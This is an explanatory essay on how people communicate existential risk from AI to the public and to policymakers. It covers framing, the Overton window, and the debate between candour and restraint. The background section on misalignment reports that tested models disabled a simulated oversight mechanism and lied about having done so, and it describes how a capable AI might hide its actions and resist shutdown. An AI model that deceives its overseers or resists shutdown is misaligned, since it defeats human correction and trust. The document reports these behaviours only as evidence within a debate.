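# Public messages about existential risk from AI: making them accurate, acceptable and tested

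## What existential risk messages are and why they are tested

An existential risk message is a public statement that some event or technology could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers, company heads, campaigners and politicians make such statements about artificial intelligence (AI) in open letters, books, testimony and speeches. Some speakers give an extinction message, saying outright that AI could kill everyone, while others mention "serious risks" without saying how serious they are.

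The people who write these messages test them because they are bad judges of their own wording. Someone who has thought about superhuman machines for ten years no longer hears the phrase "superhuman machines" as a stranger does. In a message test, researchers measure how an audience responds to different wordings or themes, often by giving each wording to a randomly chosen group and comparing the answers. The comparison can show which sentence people believe, remember or reject, but writers have to check separately whether the sentence is true.

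### Existential and catastrophic risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks into six types by scope (one person, a locality or all of humankind) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). An existential risk is global and allows no recovery. Its worst outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not meet the definition, because humanity could eventually rebuild. The definition covers more than extinction, since humanity might survive with its potential permanently and drastically reduced.

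Probability is separate in this scheme. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although physics ruled that out. A specialist who calls AI an existential risk is therefore saying how bad the outcome could be and very little about how likely it is, but listeners may well take the term as a claim about both.

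In December 2022, Congress defined existential risk in the U.S. Code as only the potential for human extinction. It also defined global catastrophic risk, which covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Researchers generally use Bostrom's broader definition of existential risk, and use catastrophic risk for very large-scale harm that may fall short of extinction.

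Writers set different thresholds for catastrophic risk. A 2025 California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an advanced AI model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. So when a state senator and a scientist both speak of catastrophic AI risk, the senator may be thinking of 51 casualties and the scientist of eight billion.

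The argument that AI poses an existential risk starts from how developers make it. They train a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Someone can switch off a weak misaligned system, but a very capable one with access to cloud computing, financial systems or power grids might hide what it was doing and resist shutdown, because it could not reach its goal once switched off. Models have already done a crude version of this in laboratory tests. When told to achieve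 a goal "at all costs", they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. If people permanently lost control of a far more capable system, what happened next would depend on its goals, and humans might not survive its pursuit of them. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

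Experts disagree about this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a loss of control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some researchers find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Anyone writing for the public therefore has to convey, in a few sentences, an extremely severe danger whose probability is disputed.

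### The Overton window

People who discuss how openly to speak about AI risk often refer to the Overton window, the range of policies or claims that a politician can back in public without the public dismissing them as extreme. The term comes from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan where Joseph Overton was senior vice president. In the mid-1990s, Overton wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on bills could still influence policy (Mackinac Center, 2025).

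He lined up every option on an issue from the least government involvement to the most. For schooling, one end of the line is no government role and the other is federal control of every child's education. Almost no politician endorses either end. The window is the stretch of the line containing the options that politicians can endorse without undue risk to their re-election. In 2006 the commentator Joshua Treviño added a scale for how accepted an idea is, with the levels unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy, and the window starts at "acceptable".

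*The myth of the Overton Window*, an essay on the politics site Slow Boring, follows same-sex marriage in the United States along that scale. In 1991 it was between unthinkable and radical. By 2003 it was acceptable or even sensible, though no candidate could win on it. After more years of advocacy and litigation, it became popular and then law. This example was chosen after it had succeeded, and people don't write such essays about ideas that stayed unthinkable.

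According to the Mackinac Center, politicians seldom move the Overton window themselves. They follow changes in what the public believes, which come slowly. For example, Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and the campaign for tough penalties in all 50 states took decades. The philosopher Brown, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, explains that Overton thought think tanks largely waste their effort when they argue directly for a policy that almost no politician will support, and that they do better to change the debate until the policy becomes thinkable. The Mackinac Center recommends finding "compelling messages that resonate with the public" as one way to do this, and message testing can help identify them.

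Overton was writing about policies, but many people have since stretched the term to cover anything that is socially acceptable to say. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* describes the window both as the acceptable range of public discourse and as the set of policies a politician can support and still win. Clay Shirky of New York University used only the first meaning when he described the window as the power of elites to set "the outside edges of acceptable conversation" (Fortune, 2016).

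The difference matters for AI because the window for policies and the window for claims can move separately. California's legislators passed a law on catastrophic risk that includes loss of control among its concerns, and they could vote for it without asserting that AI could kill everyone. The reverse happened in Europe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of an open letter on extinction from AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) pointed out in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. The claim had become acceptable enough for her to repeat in public, but repeating it did not advance binding rules that day.

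### Framing and salience

Framing means choosing which considerations to stress when describing an issue. One supporter of an AI law might describe it as protection for children, another as defence against cyberattacks and a third as insurance against human extinction, and all three could be telling the truth. A listener already has many half-formed thoughts about AI, and a frame gives some of them more weight when she forms an opinion. Every speaker has to frame the issue somehow, because no description can stress every consideration.

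Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, and it is separate from belief. A voter can agree that AI might destroy humanity and still choose a candidate based on food prices. A message that changes belief but not salience will look like a success in a survey about AI but may have no effect on an election.

The best-known complaint against extinction messages is also about salience. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from nearer harms, meaning those already visible or expected soon, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research into the harm they were doing. On this view, AI companies fight it by pointing to a bigger future harm that only they can prevent. The evidence offered is mostly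 about timing. Politicians took up the language of extinction while Europe was negotiating its AI Act, and there was later pressure to weaken the Act. This fits a deliberate strategy, but it fits just as well with executives who meant what they said and politicians who found extinction easier to grasp than statistical bias, a possibility that Kayser-Bril partly grants. In the most closely watched exchange of 2023, moreover, the executive involved steered the discussion towards nearer harms.

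### One claim in three wordings

In 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, Sam Altman published a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In it he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

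On 16 May 2023 Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows Senator Richard Blumenthal reading the 2015 sentence back to him and immediately suggesting that he "may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs". Blumenthal called that effect his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was. Altman answered by talking about jobs. He said the effect was hard to predict but the jobs that followed would be better, and that people should think of GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature".

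Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and observed that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman answer again. Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

The senators therefore heard the same worry stated bluntly, stated with hedges, and replaced by a milder concern. It helps to compare these versions on two separate properties, accuracy and acceptability. A message is accurate if the listener ends up believing something the evidence supports or, where the evidence is unsettled, correctly understands what the speaker thinks and how sure they are. It is acceptable if the speaker can say it to that audience and still be taken seriously.

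The hedged wording is true, but it would be equally true of a wave of fraud, so nobody could learn from it what Altman feared. His forecast about jobs may turn out to be right, but as a reply to a question about his biggest nightmare it misled listeners. Neither answer caused any trouble in the room. A columnist in The Japan Times (2023) wrote that the senators "seemed to go along with this". The committee heard the blunt wording word for word, and Blumenthal did not reject it or laugh at it. But he took it to mean a worry he already had, so its intended meaning was lost.

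The Decoder remarked at the time that Altman "didn't really want to answer like he had before", which leaves the reason open. He had probably not changed his mind since 2015, because two weeks after the hearing, as ABC 17 News reported, he joined hundreds of AI scientists and researchers in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. Nobody knows how much the blunt answer would have harmed him, because no second panel of senators heard it. Message tests exist to supply that comparison.

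A false claim can also be publicly acceptable. The Mackinac Center's staff say that lies can shift the Overton window, and that spreading them is wrong. They cite the mistaken belief that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to support for the war, and the huge underestimate of what Medicare would cost, which probably helped to create the programme. A claim's acceptability is no evidence that it is true. California's SB 53 now prohibits developers of the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. The law places no equivalent duty on their critics or on campaigners generally.

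### A short timeline

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about existential risk from AI in the early decades of computing, before there was an AI industry, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk repeated it in newspapers and interviews in 2014. Before 2023, though, most people who held this worry were cautious about raising it with governments, and they still disagree about whether that was wise. Kayser-Bril recalls that policymakers who talked about AI risk in those years meant problems that someone had already documented. When Congress listed examples of catastrophic and existential threats in December 2022, it named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but covered AI only under "emerging technologies".

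Two open letters changed this in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and many others called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation. The Center for AI Safety published its statement at the end of May, and the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. By September, Ursula von der Leyen had repeated its words.

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might escape control, appeared in April 2025. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of the blunt approach, published a book whose title is itself an extinction message, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March 2023 letter, began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that building it was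 safe and the public strongly supported doing so.

By 2026, official bodies were issuing warnings. On 1 July, a panel of 40 scientists and experts convened by the United Nations released its first findings, ahead of a meeting of governments in Geneva. In the UN's announcement (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

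## Deciding how openly to speak

Anyone who believes AI poses an existential risk has to decide how much of that belief to share with a given audience. Candour means saying plainly what they think the main danger is and how likely they think it is. Strategic restraint means leaving out or softening some of this so the audience listens to the rest.

A policy adviser might think there is a one-in-three chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone, and have half an hour with a legislator who knows little about the subject. She could tell him what she thinks, or she could talk about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, which worries her less but sounds more ordinary, and hope that he will support rules that help with both. People who recommend the second approach usually add that she must not say anything false, but some of their critics still call this approach lying.

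### Lying, omission, emphasis and framing

Philosophers disagree about what a lie is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition has four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. Under this definition, the adviser would be lying if she told the legislator that she saw no risk of extinction.

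The adviser could also deceive the legislator without lying, by paltering, which means making a true statement in order to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If the legislator asks the adviser whether she fears extinction and she replies "I work on bioweapons", hoping he will take that as a no, she is paltering. Altman's answer about jobs at the 2023 Senate hearing had the effect of a palter, whether or not he meant it to.

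Omission is harder to judge. Under the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by keeping quiet. But *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the other person to a false conclusion. So the adviser's silence about extinction is harmless if the legislator takes her for a bioweapons specialist with no view on extinction. But if he concludes that bioweapons were the worst thing the AI safety people could think of, her silence has misled him about what they believe.

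With selective emphasis, the adviser mentions extinction in one sentence and spends the other 29 minutes on bioweapons. The legislator now knows that the adviser holds the belief but will probably underestimate how much it matters to her. Framing is milder still, and no speaker can avoid it. It misleads only if it suggests priorities the adviser does not have.

These distinctions are even harder to draw when the speaker is uncertain. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, points out that insincerity can then vary in degree. Someone who puts the risk at one in three and calls it "conceivable" has said something true, but the legislator may well take the word to mean one in a million.

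In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, used a much wider definition of lying, under which people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe false things, regardless of intention. They were criticising people who privately thought a saner world would stop AI progress but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises certain safeguards as its models become more capable. In the most popular reply, a reader objected that this behaviour might be misleading but that most people would not call it a lie. The reader added that backing a second-best policy can be honest. For example, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided she does not pretend elsewhere that $15 is what she wants.

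The reply is right about ordinary usage. Some philosophers extend "lying" to misleading truths and even to silence, but they usually still require an intention to deceive. The legislator ends up with the same false belief whichever word we use, but the word affects the argument among colleagues, because a person accused of lying will defend her character instead of asking what her audience came to believe.

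### Soares's argument for candour

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for more than 20 years. Shortly before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who understand the danger are mostly too cowardly when they talk about it, especially in Washington. He objects to the content of what they say, and he thinks a courageous speaker can be perfectly polite.

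Soares argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. She also has grounds for confidence, because Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers have said that the problem is real. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what he knows that these people don't.

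He then argues that people who fear superintelligence often talk about something else because they expect it to be more palatable, and that they are often wrong. At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity. He thought this could begin in as little as three years.

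Mild proposals look suspicious beside extreme beliefs. If the people behind a bill say everyone is going to die but ask for annual reports, a listener who notices the mismatch may decide that they are confused or hiding something. Soares adds, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* from the book's online supplement, that a speaker's arguments about a secondary issue tend to come out slightly "off", for the same reasons that she considers it secondary. Rules against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to the risk of extinction.

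Finally, Soares explains why experienced people might get this wrong. They feel uncomfortable saying something far from the social consensus, and they mistake that discomfort for a prediction that the audience will react badly. When they do try candour, they show embarrassment, the audience responds coolly, and the prediction seems to come true. This is plausible, but it also lets Soares explain away any failure of candour by saying that the speaker lacked conviction. He supports the claim about shame and confidence with his own experience rather than a controlled comparison, though it would be easy to have the same actor deliver the same script once with confidence and once with embarrassment.

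In the discussion below the essay, Soares offered a test of whether a speaker has communicated what she sees as the core of the situation and how dire she thinks it is. To pass, she has to name the key issue, but she doesn't have to cause as much alarm as she can. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely because humanity will change course still has to say that humanity is currently heading for one.

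Soares approves of saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," and of saying that the race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity should not be running it. He even accepts a company head saying that nobody should be allowed to race, that all AI companies should ideally shut down, and that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares doesn't consider that statement cowardly, though he thinks building superintelligence may be.

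The sentences he rejects are ones that many advocates would consider sensible:

- Everyone can agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists to make bioweapons.
- Even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention, because the consequences would be so large.
- In unlikely but extreme cases AI companies put civilisation at risk, and they should be responsible for managing that.

Each one fails only if the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing or substantial. The first would be candid from someone whose main worry was bioweapons. Another commenter raised a further problem with the second. People constantly hear that they should act on a tiny chance of enormous harm, and they have learned to ignore such appeals. A speaker who believes the risk is large but argues as if it were tiny is therefore using the argument that listeners are most ready to dismiss.

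One reader noticed that the approved sentences all use "I", while the rejected ones press the listener to agree. The lists therefore differ in more than candour, and an audience that preferred the approved sentences might be responding to their grammar.

Another critic accepted that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and they feel less able to voice their real objections. He preferred to state his concerns plainly while signalling which ones he expected people to find hard to accept. For example, he treats "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares largely agreed. He said he did not want anyone to pretend, and that what he considers obvious is the narrower claim that companies are trying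 to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

### The evidence from book endorsements

Soares's main new evidence in 2025 was the advance praise for the book, which states its thesis as bluntly as its title does. He says that he and Yudkowsky emailed very famous people, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, without an introduction, and few replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately. People with whom they had a remote personal connection, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, responded at a high rate, and most of them gave a solid endorsement. Soares cannot give a figure for that group because the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

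This evidence is strongest for national security professionals, because Soares can say roughly how many were asked. He thinks they approached only seven, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The qualified statement, which Soares reprints in the online supplement, came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's AI centre. Shanahan took the book's blunt message seriously, although it didn't convince him. He doubted that AI's current path would lead to extinction, but he allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part" and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

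Five out of seven is a striking result from people with no obvious reason to flatter the authors. But they were responding to a whole book, and an adviser with half an hour cannot present that much argument. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have received a gentler book. The endorsements came largely from former officials and academics, who do not have to win elections. By contrast, Soares himself reports that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private was yet willing to endorse it publicly.

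### Two readings of SB 1047

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Soares describes it as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised friends who helped draft it to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and the need for enforceable regulation.

One of these friends concluded from the veto that the advice had been completely wrong. The friend thought the bill was only slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

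Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench existing technology companies. Both men treated AI as a normal young industry. Soares thought this happened because supporters of regulation did not say what they were afraid of. But neither politician mentions SB 1047 in the words Soares quotes, and both might have opposed a blunter bill even more strongly.

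The veto cannot settle the disagreement, as Soares admits. A piece of evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more probable under that explanation:

odds after the veto = odds before the veto × P(veto if the bill was too bold) ÷ P(veto if the bill was too timid)

If a veto was about equally likely under either account, it shouldn't have changed anyone's mind. Each friend had an account in which the bill would probably fail, so each felt confirmed. The same thing happened with later remarks by politicians. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI began to get out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was committed to a suicidal race, while Soares thought Vance was at last considering the real problem.

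The two sides could both be right about the bill, because they were also partly talking about different outcomes, passing a law and improving the public conversation. A critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the weaker version. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill designed openly around the extinction threat and had never recommended the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight.

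A year later, California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk sponsored by the same state senator. It required less of companies than the earlier bill. That fits the drafter's view of how to pass a law, but we can learn little from it about whether a bill on extinction would have changed the debate.

The drafter, a friend of Soares, shifted a little as the book endorsements arrived, telling him that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of the Overton window. But the friend added that candour working in 2025 did not show that it would have worked in 2023, when they were drafting the bill.

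### Candour as a strategy for organisations

MIRI had already decided to speak candidly. In May 2024 its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, announced in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and protect MIRI's credibility by not being weird. She rejected the advice and wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

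Duleba gave three reasons for speaking candidly. First, many organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, which left a gap for an organisation that would speak candidly. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. The third reason, which she thought was probably the most important, was the size of the request. Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and a compromise on superintelligence might save nobody. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

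She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, and that it was probably making some mistakes. A reader soon pointed out that she had allowed for the risk of being ignored but had said much less about the risk of doing harm, for instance by provoking a backlash or turning AI into a partisan issue. That risk matters less to a speaker who thinks disaster is nearly certain on the present course than to one who expects things to turn out reasonably well, and so has more to lose.

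The first of Duleba's reasons supports a division of labour, in which some groups are blunt and others are careful. Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote the 2023 attack on lying, takes a harder line. He devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan to brief politicians directly about extinction. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them to act. Most AI policy organisations, he argues, behave as though persuasion were the obstacle, and so worry about respectability and the Overton window. In his experience, most politicians have never heard the argument, and persuasion is the easiest step because people already care about staying alive.

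He uses "the Spectre" to mean whatever keeps producing respectable alternatives to telling the public and politicians about the danger. A technical person who fears extinction can join a safety team at an AI company, a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction, and a philanthropist can fund both. He says each choice is defensible, but together they meant that the public and politicians heard about the danger ten years late. ControlAI itself worked on other issues, including a campaign about deepfakes, before it turned to extinction.

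As evidence, Alfour says that 112 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign after experts had warned that politicians could not hear such a message. If the experts did say that, they were wrong, but it doesn't follow that everyone doing other work was avoiding the truth. One commenter noticed that a member of Parliament's speech about superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, the kind of technical safety group that Alfour treats as a distraction. Another thought that attention and information might be enough to get a signature, but that a law that costs companies a lot of money would need real persuasion. Alfour answered that he was building a sequence of public commitments, each harder than the last.

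He also asks readers who object that a signature isn't regulation to consider why that was their first thought. This is a weak reply because it treats every objection as a symptom. Some commenters complained more sharply about candour. They thought the deepfakes campaign had exaggerated the problem, and one suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

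### The case for careful phrasing

The best-known exchange on the other side took place in April 2026, when Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for 13 years, criticised effective altruists on X. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. Bensinger accused parts of the movement of spinning their message instead of saying what they thought, and of playing down their fears to avoid looking alarmist. He meant Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and a loosely defined group around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

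The blogger Scott Alexander replied that these people had chosen their words carefully for the public but had not hidden their beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". In Alexander's view, they did not say the situation was hopeless unless there was a pause because they did not believe it. He added that readers often told him his own writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI's had put them off.

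Bensinger answered that he had never asked anyone to call the situation hopeless. He also thought the quotations proved too little, because Amodei had given his figure on stage in reply to a question and outsiders have no idea what "really, really badly" means. He argued for judging an organisation's candour by its average statement, with more weight on prominent ones. By that standard, a frightening sentence in an interview does not make up for telling lawmakers that the long-term risks are abstract and distant.

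A third participant, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, faulted both of them. He thought Bensinger had caricatured the Open Philanthropy staff and lumped them together with Anthropic's leaders, who believe different things. As far as he could tell, both groups were being reasonably honest. He believed Amodei put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, which Shlegeris considered badly mistaken but sincere. He also thought Alexander blamed MIRI for too much. In his view, people doubt Amodei's warnings because they sound implausible, and most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI. Alexander withdrew his suggestion that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other groups, and Bensinger apologised for sloppy phrasing.

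If Shlegeris is right about the 5%, most of Amodei's 25% must refer to something other than AI escaping control, and Alexander guessed that it was largely dictatorship. A listener who took the 25% as the chance of human extinction would be badly wrong, even though Amodei had answered the question with a number. This example supports Bensinger's complaint about vague wording, but it doesn't show that anyone was hiding a belief.

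Differences in belief explain a good deal of what looks like timidity. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his own reasoning had led him since 2010 to expect that superintelligence would probably kill or severely disempower everyone if built under anything close to current conditions. He became less sure once he gave weight to the many thoughtful people who disagreed. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about technology that does not exist yet, and much less over what they dared to say. Both his original estimate and his adjusted one are sincere, so even if he wants to be candid, he still has to decide which to give a legislator.

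The same difficulty affects what people recommend. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a commenter writing from the perspective of someone with a 25% estimate said he could not honestly announce that AI development "should stop", because he could imagine many ways of stopping it that would make things worse. He compared such a call to that of Iranian leftists, who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and then had to live with what replaced it. Another commenter replied that people with this view often wish development would stop but see no good way to do it, and so tell outsiders only that stopping is naive.

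Alexander's most damaging charge was that blunt warnings had helped to start the race. He blamed MIRI for introducing DeepMind's founders to investors, drawing Altman and Musk into AI, and spreading excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had always added that superintelligence might destroy the world, but investors paid more attention to how powerful it would be. Altman's history fits this, since he co-founded OpenAI some months after his 2015 warning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces OpenAI's founding to the movement's "doomer" writings. Bensinger called the story about MIRI a myth and said MIRI had always been extremely careful about messages that might speed up AI. Shlegeris thought Alexander's charge was unfair.

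Even if the charge is true, it applies mainly to warnings that reach people who can profit from them. An investor who learns that AI will be immensely powerful can invest in it, but a voter or legislator usually sees the same claim as a reason for concern. A newer worry concerns the general public. Transformer linked a violent attack to the same writings and suggested that the movement had warned the public before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

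Muehlhauser and Soares judge the results of careful advocacy against different goals. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest obstacle is a lack of political will, so he wants people who believe the blunt version to argue it loudly and repeatedly. But he credits most concrete progress, such as government AI safety institutes, Europe's draft code of practice and export controls on chips, to dozens of people who worked for years mostly behind the scenes. Soares sees nothing in years of careful advocacy that would prevent superintelligence. Restraint has a decent record if the measures Muehlhauser cites would greatly reduce the danger, but it has achieved very little if only a worldwide halt would help.

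### Tests a speaker can apply

A speaker can begin by asking whether her listener would feel misled if he later learned everything she believes. The adviser who talked only about bioweapons should expect trouble if the legislator finds her article about extinction the following week. She could have prevented it by saying, "I'm talking about bioweapons because the bill covers them, but they aren't my biggest worry about AI. I'm happy to tell you what is."

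The philosopher William MacAskill ran into this problem after he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When Bensinger published *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood his views. But he had some sympathy for the complaint that the review had a "missing mood", since many readers would not know what else he believed. He then wrote that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable and that the current situation was "f-ing crazy". Two such sentences in the review would have prevented much of the confusion without changing its argument.

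People who apply this test in their heads tend to conclude that they pass. It is more reliable to ask the listener, at the end of the meeting, what he thinks the speaker's biggest worry is.

In another thought experiment, Soares asks people in Washington who concentrate on bioweapons whether they would still want to deal with bioweapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. Anyone who would has a real priority, but the rest are guessing what their audience will accept. They should check that guess, because the official at Soares's dinner was already more worried than the guests who were being careful with him.

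A probability is clear only if the speaker names the outcome. "A 25% chance that it goes badly" could mean extinction, dictatorship or mass unemployment, and the listener will choose one. A speaker in Muehlhauser's position can give both of his estimates in one sentence by saying that his own reasoning points to disaster but other experts' disagreement makes him less sure.

The minimum wage example suggests telling the audience whether a policy proposal is the speaker's first choice or only the best she thinks can pass. Following a model from Soares, she can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree with her, state what she believes, offer to explain her reasons whenever he likes, and propose working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. She can then still ask him to vote for annual safety reports.

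## Turning a view of the future into something people can repeat

A legislator who hears a candid account of AI risk may soon have to explain it to a colleague, who will hear only what the legislator remembers. The speaker therefore needs a shareable model, a simplified account of how AI could develop and go wrong that a listener can restate correctly. These accounts range from one sentence to a story of about 50 pages. Listeners can easily repeat a short account, but it leaves out the reasons, so they supply their own. When an account is long enough to include the reasons, each listener passes on a different part.

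### One sentence

The best-known short message about existential risk from AI is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a US congressman and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

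Such different people could all sign the statement because it commits them to very little. It gives no probability, date, policy or explanation of how AI would kill everyone. One signer might put the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, and one might fear terrorists who use AI while another fears AI that escapes human control. Altman could sign it and continue building more powerful models. This suited the organisers, who thought experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and wanted to show how many others shared them. People can repeat the statement to show who is worried, but it doesn't explain why the signers are worried.

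The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives listeners a sense of scale and points to dangers that governments already try to manage. When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the comparison does little to explain how AI could become dangerous. Viruses don't make plans and people decide whether to launch warheads, while many of the signers were worried about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. A listener who knows only the statement could reasonably picture AI as another kind of weapon.

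Even a short statement can change meaning when it is repeated. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The scientists had agreed only, in a 22-word statement, that the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, and a risk can deserve that even if it is much less likely. In its headline, the organisation that published the statement turned a claim about priorities into a claim about the size of the risk.

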